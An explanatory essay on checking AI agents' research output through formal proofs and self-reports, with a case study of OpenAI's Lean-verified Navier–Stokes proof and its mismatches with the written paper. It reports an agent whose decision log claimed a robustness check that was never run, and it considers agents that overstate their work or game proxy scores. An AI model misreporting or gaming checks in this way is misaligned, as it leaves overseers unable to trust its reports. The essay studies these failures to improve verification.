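# Can proofs or summary reports from AI agents make their research cheaper to check?

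## What checking costs and what a proof or report could save

AI agents are programs that use a large language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They write code, run it and use the result to decide what to do next. Researchers now give them parts of scientific work, and they produce a lot of output. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let one agent spend two days looking for ways to train a small language model faster. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. VentureBeat reports that the same system ran 126 experiments in one night, far more than anyone could check carefully the next morning.

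Suppose a researcher gives an agent a question in the evening, and by morning it has produced code, a table of results and a write-up that reads well. She has to decide what to believe. She can do a full check, which means examining the work herself without relying on the agent's account of it, but this may take as much time as the agent saved. Or she can trust the result and risk a false acceptance, which means accepting a result that is wrong. It is an open question whether the agent can also provide something that lets her decide with less work and no loss of accuracy.

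In *Integration and Collaboration in AI Research Work*, the economist who blogs as paulgp describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to measure how shares perform after a company first lists on the stock market. The agent worked alone for about 25 minutes and produced code, a figure, a table and a main estimate. It estimated that American listings from 1975 to 2021 had an average abnormal return of −19.7% against a market index over three years, which fitted the published literature. paulgp had also asked for a log of every methodological decision. The log listed a robustness check, a second way of computing the returns, that the agent had never carried out. The repository contained no code or figure for it.

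When paulgp then asked for the missing analysis, it gave −17.8%, so the headline result held. But the log had been false, and reading it more closely would not have exposed that. Asking whether the agent's first-day returns matched the published ones revealed that the agent had built everything on monthly data, from which first-day returns can't be recovered. A rebuild on daily data confirmed the main result. paulgp's explanation is that such work has become far easier to do, while verifying it has eased much less, so researchers pile up unchecked results.

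An agent can make its research easier to check in two broad ways. It can supply a formal proof, which a proof assistant (Lean is the best known) checks step by step, or a self-report, which is a structured account of what it did and what went wrong, for a person to read. The agent's honesty doesn't matter for a proof, because the proof assistant checks it the same way whoever wrote it. A report is useful only to the extent that it accurately describes what the agent did. In both cases, a person still has to check something after the proof or report has passed, and this can be a small part of the work or most of it.

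### Certificates

The idea that whoever produces a result should also supply evidence for it is much older than AI agents. A certificate is evidence delivered with a result so that someone can check the result without redoing the work. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) calls an algorithm "certifying" if it returns a certificate with every output. A separate program, the checker, takes the input, the output and the certificate, and accepts or rejects the output. The checker is usually far simpler than the program it checks.

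Take the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. An ordinary program answers 21, and the user has to trust it. The extended version of Euclid's algorithm returns two more numbers, −3 and 7, such that

−3 × 1071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

The user can confirm by hand that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. These two checks are enough, because any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides the left side of the equation. It therefore divides 21, so no common divisor is larger than 21. The user doesn't need to know how the program found −3 and 7, or why such a pair always exists.

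This old trick became a design principle because of a bug in LEDA, a software library for problems about graphs and geometry that Mehlhorn and Näher were building. From 1991 it included a test for whether a graph is planar, that is, whether it can be drawn on paper without any edges crossing. For a planar graph, the program returned an embedding, in effect a drawing. For a non-planar graph, it returned only "no". In 1993 a researcher sent them a planar drawing of a graph that the program had declared non-planar. The algorithm was well known to be correct, but the programmer had made a mistake in implementing it, and the mistake affected the answer for which the program gave no evidence. Mehlhorn and Näher then made the program justify its "no" by pointing to one of two forbidden patterns, at least one of which appears in every non-planar graph. At first, the running time grew with the square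 of the graph's size, whereas the old program's had grown in proportion to it. It took them some time to find a method as fast as the old one.

McConnell and colleagues count over a hundred certifying algorithms, and they prove that any deterministic program can produce a weak kind of certificate with at most a constant-factor slowdown. But the proof assumes that someone already has a formal proof of the program's correctness, and nobody has one for a language model. Someone also has to devise a suitable certificate for each new kind of problem, which they call an art form. If the checker rejects a result, the user cannot tell whether the output is wrong or only the certificate is.

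### Proof-carrying code

Mehlhorn and Näher wanted protection from their own mistakes. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) considers the harder case in which the user has no reason to trust the program's producer. In its setting, an operating system has to run a stranger's program inside its own protected memory, where a fault could do great damage.

The consumer of the code publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each. A mechanical procedure computes a logical formula, the verification condition, from the program's instructions. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy. The producer must find a proof and attach it to the code. The consumer recomputes the formula from the code it receives and runs a small validator to confirm that the attached proof proves that formula. The consumer then executes the program without further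 checks. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the validation fails or the altered program is still safe.

So the untrusted party does the hard work of producing the proof, and a small trusted program only has to check it. The difference in effort was large even then. A forerunner of the 1997 paper, Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), tried the method on packet filters, short programs that select network traffic. Validating a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, once per program. Necula and Lee could generate these proofs automatically, but the filters contained no loops, and they named proof generation for programs in general as one of the most serious obstacles to practical use. AI might change this. Formal proofs are tedious and expensive for people to write, as Cook notes in *Automation and Validation*, but that would matter less if the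 system that produces a result could also produce the proof.

The proof establishes exactly what the policy asks for and nothing more. One of Necula's examples is a hand-written machine-code function that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires that it read only valid memory and return an integer, so a function that always returned zero would also pass. To guarantee a correct sum, someone must add that requirement to the specification, the precise statement of what a program or theorem is supposed to establish, and the specification itself must be right. Cook thinks errors are more likely there than in the proof, because people can easily set out to prove the wrong thing, while a false proof would have to exploit an unknown bug in the proof assistant. While working on Amazon's drone programme, he had looked at formally verified collision-avoidance software. Its guarantee held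 for two objects flying at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude, conditions in which the software would hardly be needed.

### Soundness and completeness

Factoring is an extreme example of a problem whose answer is harder to find than to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication. With numbers of several hundred digits, the search becomes practically impossible, while the check still takes a split second. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that the security of the internet depends on this difference.

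The multiplication check is sound, since it rejects every wrong pair of factors, and complete, since every right pair can pass it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, a 2026 paper on training models to give checkable answers, states the two properties formally. Write x for a problem, z for a proposed solution, and v(x, z) for the verdict of the verifier, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) then requires:

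- soundness: for every x and every z, if the answer in z is wrong, then v(x, z) = 0;
- completeness: for every x, if the answer that the producer gives is right, then v(x, z) = 1.

"Every z" includes solutions built to fool the verifier, so a good record of catching honest mistakes does not establish soundness. Neither property requires the producer to be right all the time. An agent that fails on half its problems can still be perfectly checkable if the verifier catches its failures.

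When the verifier is a person or a language model, the definitions describe an ideal. The classical theory, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces to work by Goldwasser and colleagues in 1989, models the verifier as an algorithm that executes each check exactly. Tired readers and models working near the limits of their knowledge do not. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model questioned another and then accepted or rejected its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the verdicts fell to near chance because the verifier knew too little to catch bad arguments or recognise good ones.

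A clean verifier is a procedure that reliably tells right results from wrong ones with little effort. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists the properties such a verifier has. Everybody agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the verdict closely matches the solution's real quality. Developers can use such a verifier to train models, so Wei expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Karpathy's system comes close to having one. The agent changes the training script, trains for about five minutes, and keeps the change only if a measured error score improves, so the decision doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of its own idea. The score doesn't show whether the changes help elsewhere, so Karpathy applied the 20 changes to a larger model and found that it trained 11% faster.

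### When a report pays for itself

Without a clean verifier, the researcher has to read the agents' reports. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to read every report, how long it takes to fully check the results she doubts after reading, and how much she loses by accepting wrong results.

In this invented example, an agent delivers 100 results, 20 of them wrong. A full check takes 4 hours and finds any error, so checking everything takes 400 hours. Each result comes with a report that takes 15 minutes to read, or 25 hours for all 100. After reading the reports, the researcher flags 23 results, 15 wrong and 8 right, and spends 92 hours fully checking them. Her total is 117 hours, which saves 283 hours but misses 5 errors. Using the reports is better than checking everything if a missed error later wastes less than about 57 hours of her time (283 / 5). It is better than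 accepting everything unread only if a missed error wastes more than about 8 hours (117 hours / 15 errors caught).

Now suppose that wrong results come with the more convincing reports, because agents that worked carefully list their doubts while agents that went wrong write smooth reports that raise none. The researcher again flags 23 results, but this time 4 are wrong and 19 are right. She still spends 117 hours, and 16 errors pass. If she had picked 23 results at random, she would have caught between 4 and 5 errors on average and saved the 25 hours she spent reading reports. Relying on the reports is no longer the best policy, however much harm a missed error does. If a missed error is as bad as losing fewer than 20 hours of work, she does best to accept everything, and if it is worse than losing 20 hours, she does best to check everything.

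Worse, she may not notice that the reports are misleading. If she finds 4 errors among her 23 suspects, where she might have found 15, the low count looks like a sign of good work. To find out, she has to run full checks on some results she did not flag. Checking 20 of those would take 80 hours and turn up, on average, one or two errors if the reports are informative and about four if they are misleading.

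The general form is short. Let p be the share of results that are wrong, r the hours to read a report, c the hours for a full check, and L the hours lost to each false acceptance. Let d be the share of wrong results that the researcher flags after reading, and a the share of right results that she flags needlessly. The cost per result is then

r + c[pd + (1 − p)a] + p(1 − d)L.

Comparing this with the cost of checking everything (c) and of accepting everything (pL) shows that reports can be the cheapest policy at some value of L only if

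r / c < (1 − p)(d − a).

In the favourable example, the left side is about 0.06 and the right side is 0.52, so much longer reports would still help. In the unfavourable one, d is smaller than a, so the right side is negative and no report is short enough to help. Any real case therefore requires an estimate of d − a, which is how much more often wrong work is flagged than correct work. Experiments on human readers measure something close to this difference, and agents that oversell their work reduce it.

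A formal proof changes the entries in the sum. Suppose the agent can prove 60 of the 80 right results and fails to prove the other 20. The checker's running time is negligible. The researcher spends half an hour on each proved result to make sure that the specification says what she cares about, which comes to 30 hours, and does full checks of the remaining 40 results, which takes 160. Her total of 190 hours is well above the 117 for informative reports, but no error passes unless she misjudges a specification, so the proofs win once a missed error costs more than about 15 hours. Of her 190 hours, 80 go on right results that came without a proof, and that is what incompleteness costs. (None of these sums includes the price of producing the proofs or reports, which for proofs may be considerable.)

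### Eight tiers of verification signal

Fields differ in the checks they allow. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of research agents, gives a rough guide to these differences. It ranks verification signals in eight tiers by soundness and by resistance to gaming, meaning how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right. The last column below draws on the survey's discussion of how checks fail.

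| Tier | Strongest check available | Example | How a wrong claim can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Proof assistant | Theorem proving | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
| II | Executable tests | Coding agents | The program works only on the inputs that the tests cover |
| III | Physical experiment or simulator | Automated laboratories | The measurement is right and the explanation is wrong |
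| IV | Cited sources | Literature research | The source is real but does not support the conclusion |
| V | Proxy score or learned reward | Agents that optimise a metric | The agent raises the score without doing the task |
| VI | Human expert's judgment | Human–AI collaboration | The expert adopts the agent's framing |
| VII | Agreement among agents, or logs | Multi-agent systems | The agents share a mistake |
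| VIII | The model's own judgment | Language model as judge | The model favours its own or longer answers |

Ding and colleagues rank checks by their independence from the agent being checked, which is why they place a human expert four tiers below a set of software tests. An agent can persuade an expert that its work is right, but persuasion has no effect on a test. The ranking does not measure how much a check covers, though. A test settles only a narrow question, and it takes an expert to notice when that question is the wrong one.

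The survey's ladder also rests on judgment, with no measured error rate for any tier, and the boundaries between tiers are unclear. The survey discusses learned verifiers, which are themselves models and can be gamed, under tier V, but its appendix lists the same family of methods under tier II. The ladder gives a rough idea of how many errors each kind of check will miss, but not of how long the check will take. A laboratory experiment, for example, is more reliable than a model's opinion but may take weeks.

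Few research agents are tested in the outside world. Of the 26 works that Ding and colleagues coded in detail, 2 reported such a test, for example a laboratory trial, while 16 relied at least partly on a language model as reviewer. Among the 24 that were runnable systems, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces that others would need to reproduce a run. These release figures are the most reliable in the survey, because a second coder agreed with the first 90% of the time on what a system had released, but only 50% of the time on how autonomous it was. Many of the claims that such systems make come from hard-to-check tasks, which have no clean verifier, on which experts may disagree, and which may take nearly as much work to check as to do.

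Tiers apply to individual claims, so a single piece of work usually spans several. In paulgp's study of new listings, rerunning the code can confirm that it yields −19.7% (tier II), but an economist has to judge whether the market index was a sensible benchmark (tier VI). The robustness check in the log was supported only by the agent's statement (tier VIII) until somebody looked for the code. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-checked claim tends to make the claims presented with it seem more credible. They find the same gap even in formal proofs. A proof assistant can place a proof in tier I, but the mathematician's statement must first be translated into the formal language, a step called formalization, and the only evidence that the translation is faithful may be a model's opinion.

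## A machine-checked proof: OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result

Proof assistants can check mathematical proofs reliably, so if formal proofs make AI research easier to check anywhere, they should do so in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. It published a 166-page paper and a proof in Lean. A referee who approves an ordinary paper vouches for both the theorem and the written argument. The Lean proof is very strong evidence for the theorem, but much weaker evidence that the argument in the paper is correct.

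### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs, all in one formal language. de Moura, in *Lean*, a set of slides on the system he created, defines an odd number in a single line:

`def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1`

In words, n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some natural number k. His theorem is that the square of an odd number is odd. To prove it, he takes the k for n and gives 2k² + 2k as the corresponding number for n². That leaves the equation (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which an arithmetic routine proves.

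The user gives commands, called tactics, which Lean turns into a complete low-level proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of the logic, so a bug in a tactic can't get an invalid proof accepted. de Moura also shows a failed attempt to prove that 3 is odd, using k = 2. The claim is true, but the kernel rejects the proof because k = 2 would require 3 = 5. A bug in the kernel could still let an invalid proof through, so users can export a proof and check it with other, independently written kernels.

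Lean lets a user skip a proof in two ways. Someone who can't yet prove a step can write `sorry` in place of the proof, and Lean issues a warning but continues as if the step were proved. Anyone can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Both are easy to detect because one command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any leftover `sorry`. The listing for uda-lab's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, which formalizes older existence theorems for the Navier–Stokes equations, contains only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic.

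As with proof-carrying code, the guarantee covers only the statement as written. Suppose a user mistakenly defines "odd" as n = 2k. Lean then accepts a theorem named "the square of an odd number is odd", but what has been proved is that the square of an even number is even. The reader therefore still has to read the final statement and every definition it uses, back to the ones in Lean's library that she already trusts. She can skip the proofs, and also the intermediate lemmas if she only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

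### Checking the question instead of the answer

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that this division of labour applies to overseeing AI in general. Colleagues in his laboratory had worried that models write faster than anyone can read, and that people who skim the output grow confident without understanding it. Miranda replies that they have assumed the reader must take in everything. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is long and most people can't audit it, but the theorem is short. If both are written in Lean, a person only has to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, and confirm that the statement expresses Fermat's claim. Lean's kernel checks the proof.

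He wrote this in April 2026 and added a note the next month, after an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. He argues that as models' arguments outgrow experts' ability to check them, informal review will not keep up and formalization will matter more. He thinks translating mathematics into Lean is still hard, and he considers a valid proof of a wrong statement worse than no proof. He would extend the approach to most of what people care about, including love, but his working examples all come from mathematics and software.

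The argument holds only if the statement is much shorter than the proof and someone reads the statement carefully. An earlier claim about the Navier–Stokes problem shows why the reading matters. In January 2026, on the Lean community's chat forum, Vergo and Skrivan (2026) discussed the claim, which relied on an existing formal statement of the problem. Skrivan remembered the collection of statements as mostly AI-generated, and when he read this one he judged it wrong. He objected in part to a quantity T in the definition of a solution, presumably the time for which the solution lasts. The code makes T an ordinary real number, which is always finite, whereas the official problem concerns all future times, and no kernel would detect that mismatch.

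### The announcement

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves, treating it as a continuous substance. The open question was whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. The official description asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B are that smooth solutions always exist, in unbounded space (A) or in a periodic box (B). Statements C and D are that smooth solutions can break down, in unbounded space (C) or in a periodic box (D).

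OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims C and D. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth external force acts on it. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches, spinning ever faster while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, took another 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version.

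So the certificate added about a fifth to the elapsed time. Its share of the cost is unclear because OpenAI reports roughly 130 billion output tokens (units of generated text) for the Navier–Stokes effort, with no separate figure for the Lean step. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates $6–10 million from the public price of OpenAI's best available model.

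A person has to read the statements of the two theorems, which the description of the code in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* puts in plain language. One is that in unbounded space, for any positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. The other is a similar theorem for the periodic box. The repository also gives instructions for checking the proofs independently with a tool named Comparator.

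The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a blow-up counts if an external force helps to produce it. A reader can settle this without opening the proof, because alternative C in the official problem description allows a force as long as it is smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote that description, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled to see the problem solved. His reaction is good evidence that OpenAI answered the right question, but somebody still has to read the Lean definitions of "smooth", "solution" and "energy" to establish that they are the right ones.

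Mathematicians accepted the theorem quickly. On the day of the announcement, Howlett wrote in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that a Lean certificate all but guarantees that a proof is correct. Two weeks later, Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the code had compiled as expected and that the community seemed to accept the theorem on that basis.

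Mathematicians did not learn much from the proof. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Gómez-Serrano complained that readers can't tell from the paper which parts are important and which are routine, though he thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on closely related problems, called the paper terribly written. Still, few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong, which NPR attributes to the Lean code.

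### How a false argument can get a valid Lean proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the code provides no basis for such confidence in the paper. They distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization (formalization by an AI system). One is to find a Lean proof of a given theorem, using a written proof as a guide. The other is to translate a whole text faithfully, so that each definition, lemma and argument in Lean corresponds to one on the page. Lean can confirm that a model has found a proof, but not that a translation is faithful, because the written text is never part of its input.

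Their simplest example is a piece of school algebra. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

The theorem, that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, is true, but the written proof starts with a wrong factorization. It gives p a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, and concludes that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². That product expands to x³ + x² − x − 1, which is a different polynomial. At x = 0, p equals 1 and the product equals −1. The proof also claims that both factors are non-negative when x ≥ −1, but x − 1 is negative for every x below 1.

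Bastounis and colleagues gave this argument to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to write the same argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model found the correct multiplicities of the roots, which give p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. The theorem follows because a square can't be negative and x + 1 isn't negative when x ≥ −1. This repair helps someone who only wants the theorem, but it is a false acceptance for someone who wants to know whether the written proof is right, because the original argument was wrong and Lean reported no errors.

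This happens because a model in this position revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem. If the written argument is wrong, a faithful translation can never pass, so the model can succeed only by finding a different proof. A model can also replace the written proof when it is correct. Bastounis and colleagues supplied a correct proof that the diagonal entries of A² have a nonnegative sum when A is a real symmetric matrix. The written proof first changes to coordinates in which A is diagonal. The model instead gave a shorter, valid proof that skips this step and writes the sum directly as a sum of squares.

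### Two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof

Bastounis and colleagues then compared parts of OpenAI's paper with the Lean code. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns functions of two variables that repeat with period 1 in each. Write N for the rate of change along a fixed direction, (√2 − 1, 1). For a function F whose average is zero, the lemma takes the function φ, also with average zero, that solves Nφ = F, and it limits the size of φ in terms of the size of F. Let ‖F‖ᵣ be the largest absolute value that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two versions are

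- in the paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- in Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where the constants C and K depend on m but not on F. To control m derivatives of φ, the paper needs control of m + 4 derivatives of F and the Lean code needs m + 5. The Lean bound is weaker, because a function's next derivative can be far larger than all the earlier ones.

The extra derivative comes from a slightly wasteful calculation. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. Solving for φ means dividing each wave by a number that may be as small as about 1/|k|, which can make the wave larger by a factor of about |k|. Taking m derivatives of φ adds another m powers of |k|. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, which leaves terms of size 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the sum of such terms is finite if the exponent is above 2, so four extra derivatives are enough.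 The Lean proof needs a fifth because it uses an auxiliary lemma that sums terms of size 1/|k|⁴, one power more than necessary.

This calculation, which a reader who knows some Fourier analysis can follow in a few minutes, suggests that the printed bound is right. The mismatch therefore reveals no error in the paper, but the Lean code is not evidence for Lemma 8.6 as printed. A mathematician who wanted to reuse the lemma could rely on Lean for the five-derivative version, but she would have to check the argument for the four-derivative version herself, as with any other paper.

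At equation (10.19), a bound on the effect of pressure, the code and the paper differ more deeply. The bound belongs to a proof that two solutions of the same flow problem must be identical. Let w be the difference between their velocities. The proof examines w in a region whose width grows with a number R, and it has to limit what the difference in pressure contributes near the edge of that region. Let A measure how sharply w varies within the region and B how large w is there. The limits on the pressure term are

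- in the paper: (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]
- in Lean: C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)]

The final terms agree once the factor 1/R is multiplied in, but only the Lean version contains A. An inequality in the paper limits B in terms of A, but deriving the printed bound from the Lean bound would require a limit on A in terms of B.

The arguments behind the two bounds also differ. Both use Riesz transforms, operations that recover pressure from velocity. The paper cites a published theorem that bounds these transforms when functions are measured by the 3/2 power of their size. The Lean proof measures functions by their squares, which makes the corresponding bound easy to prove but introduces a derivative of w and with it the quantity A. A plausible reason is that a paper can cite a theorem, while a Lean proof must include a formal proof of everything it uses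 or find one in the library, so easier facts save work. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's bound holds only at almost every moment.

GPT-6 Astra, the model that had produced the Lean version, could also point out both mismatches, in a little over three minutes each. The users had told it which passage to examine and that they suspected a mistranslation, which may make a model more likely to find one. A model can therefore search for mismatches quickly, but a person still has to confirm what it finds. Bastounis and colleagues describe confirming these two by hand, against both the paper and the code, as delicate and very time-consuming.

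The two examples can't supply an error rate, because Bastounis and colleagues chose them and did not count how many lemmas in the paper do match the code. From a preliminary look, they expect substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They make no claim about whether the written Navier–Stokes proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and his view carries weight because he is a critic who has studied it.

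OpenAI replied in the same article that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This fits the evidence but doesn't defend the paper, because if there are two proofs, Lean has checked one and people are trying to read the other. OpenAI describes the code as a formalization of the "results presented in" the paper, which is accurate for the main theorem but misleading for a reader who takes it to cover the lemmas.

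One could discard the written proof and have a model translate the Lean proof back into English. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would then have to check that the translation is faithful, which is the original problem in reverse. They are right that faithfulness isn't guaranteed, but this would still be an improvement, because the translation would start from a proof known to be valid and any mistake would be in how it describes that proof.

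### What the impossibility theorem shows

Bastounis and colleagues also make a much larger claim, that faithful automatic translation is harder than any computational problem. Their argument starts from an imaginary textbook whose author lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ. For one polynomial on the list, the author defines m as the smallest natural number n for which the equation setting it to 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(m + 1) and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

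The identity is trivial, but the sentence makes sense only if m exists. For some polynomials every n has a solution, so there is no m. Showing that a given n has no solution requires ruling out infinitely many candidates, and there are infinitely many values of n to try. Bastounis and colleagues prove that when k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial whether m exists. Even an algorithm with access to an imaginary device that solves the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program ever stops, could not do it. With more elaborate definitions of the same kind, they can make the problem as hard as they like.

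They also show how a translation can pass Lean's check in such a case. Take the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n. Every n has a solution, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so m does not exist. But Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets m = 0 and r = 1 without warning, and Lean accepts the identity for a number that the textbook left undefined.

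This is a useful warning about default values, since a person reading a Lean statement could easily miss one. The general theorem is less relevant to practice. It rules out a translator that always answers, is always right, and handles every polynomial on the list, but it allows one that may reply "I can't tell". Human translators face the same obstacle, and mathematics copes because authors have to prove that an object exists before they use it. A translator can ask for that proof and flag its absence without deciding whether the object exists. The two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof don't involve undecidable questions, and anyone can see the difference between m + 4 and m + 5 by comparing the two lines.

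A project at Meta provides better evidence that mistranslation is a practical problem. Bastounis and colleagues recount that in the spring of 2026, Meta announced it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users soon checked parts of the collection themselves. Jack McCarthy examined one book in which the project claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and he could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent examined the algebraic geometry and concluded that the project had proved only what Lean's community library, Mathlib, already contained. These are forum comments on a small part of the collection. Still, the statements themselves were wrong, which is more serious than an unfaithful proof of a correct statement.

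A textbook is also a bad case for Miranda's argument. The Navier–Stokes code leads up to two main theorems, so a reader can concentrate on those, but a library is useful only if each of its statements means what people think it means. Reading 45,000 declarations at five minutes each would take 3,750 hours.

### Proofs that arrive faster than papers can explain them

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of further results from its internal model, 722 manuscripts in all according to The Next Web. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI offers Lean formalizations of "many" of the proofs, promises more, and estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If a referee needed one working week per manuscript, checking all 722 would take her about 14 years. If she only wants to know whether a formalized result is true, she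 can read its statement carefully instead of spending a week on the manuscript. The unformalized results would still need the full check, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors, according to The Next Web.

Later that month OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. The proof is supposed to show that the theory exists mathematically, which is the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem, but not the second half, known as the mass gap. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page written proof while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it, and Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians complained about the secrecy.

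On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists had checked that the Lean formalization matched the official problem. They published the code, about a million lines, but kept the written proof private and said they did not claim to understand it fully. Miranda had recommended almost exactly this. The five experts accepted the result about two weeks after it was announced, though referees might have needed years to check the proof. The statement was probably hard to check, because someone had to express in Lean what it means for a quantum field theory to exist.

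Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof without a paper. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, was found with the AI model Claude and released as 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several proof checkers. According to Understanding AI, the proof could now be wrong only if all those checkers had unnoticed bugs. The Lean code could also misstate the hypothesis, but this omission matters little here because the hypothesis is short: all the non-trivial zeros of one particular function have real part ½. Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result that day. Two days later nobody outside their team had checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

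Finding out whether a theorem is true now takes far less work. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) roughly estimates that formalizing the 166-page paper by hand would have taken 132,800 person-hours, or 800 hours a page. OpenAI's figure of 17 hours is not directly comparable, because OpenAI does not say how many agents were running. Cook's estimate is also for translating the paper, and the mismatches between the paper and the Lean proof show that the agents did something easier, which was to prove the same theorem by any route Lean would accept. Even with generous allowances for both differences, the saving is enormous, and the people who benefit from it need to read only the theorem's statement.

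Checking whether the paper is right takes about as much work as before. Somebody has to work through its 166 pages, and the Lean code can be used to support a lemma only after a comparison like the one Bastounis and colleagues made for two bounds. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in the Lean community, said at a Royal Society meeting in October that the AI laboratories are doing only one part of the job.

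Learning something from a proof has not become easier either, and for many mathematicians that is the main reason to want one. A statement initiated by 25 Fields medallists in September called problem-solving a tool and a proxy for understanding. Buckmaster's experience shows that verifying a proof can be very different from understanding it. He and Alpöge had a Lean-verified proof for the Euler equations by 22 August, but kept working on a version people could read. They published in a hurry on 7 September after news of their progress leaked, and Buckmaster apologised for one of the three papers, which he described as "AI slop".

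## Programs delivered with formal proofs

A program can come with a machine-checked proof, as in proof-carrying code. The proof covers every permitted input, not just those someone thought to test. But most programs start from a few sentences of English, unlike the Navier–Stokes problem, which had an official statement long before anyone solved it. Someone therefore has to write a formal statement of what the program should do as well as the proof, and increasingly an agent writes both.

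### How a verifier checks a program

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny method returns the largest number in a list:

```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures m in a
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |a|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |a|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
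    invariant m in a
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the caller must supply a non-empty list. The `ensures` lines are the postconditions that the method must guarantee, namely that no element of the list is larger than m and that m is in the list. The specification needs both postconditions, because a method could meet the first by returning a number larger than anything in the list, and the second by always returning the first element.

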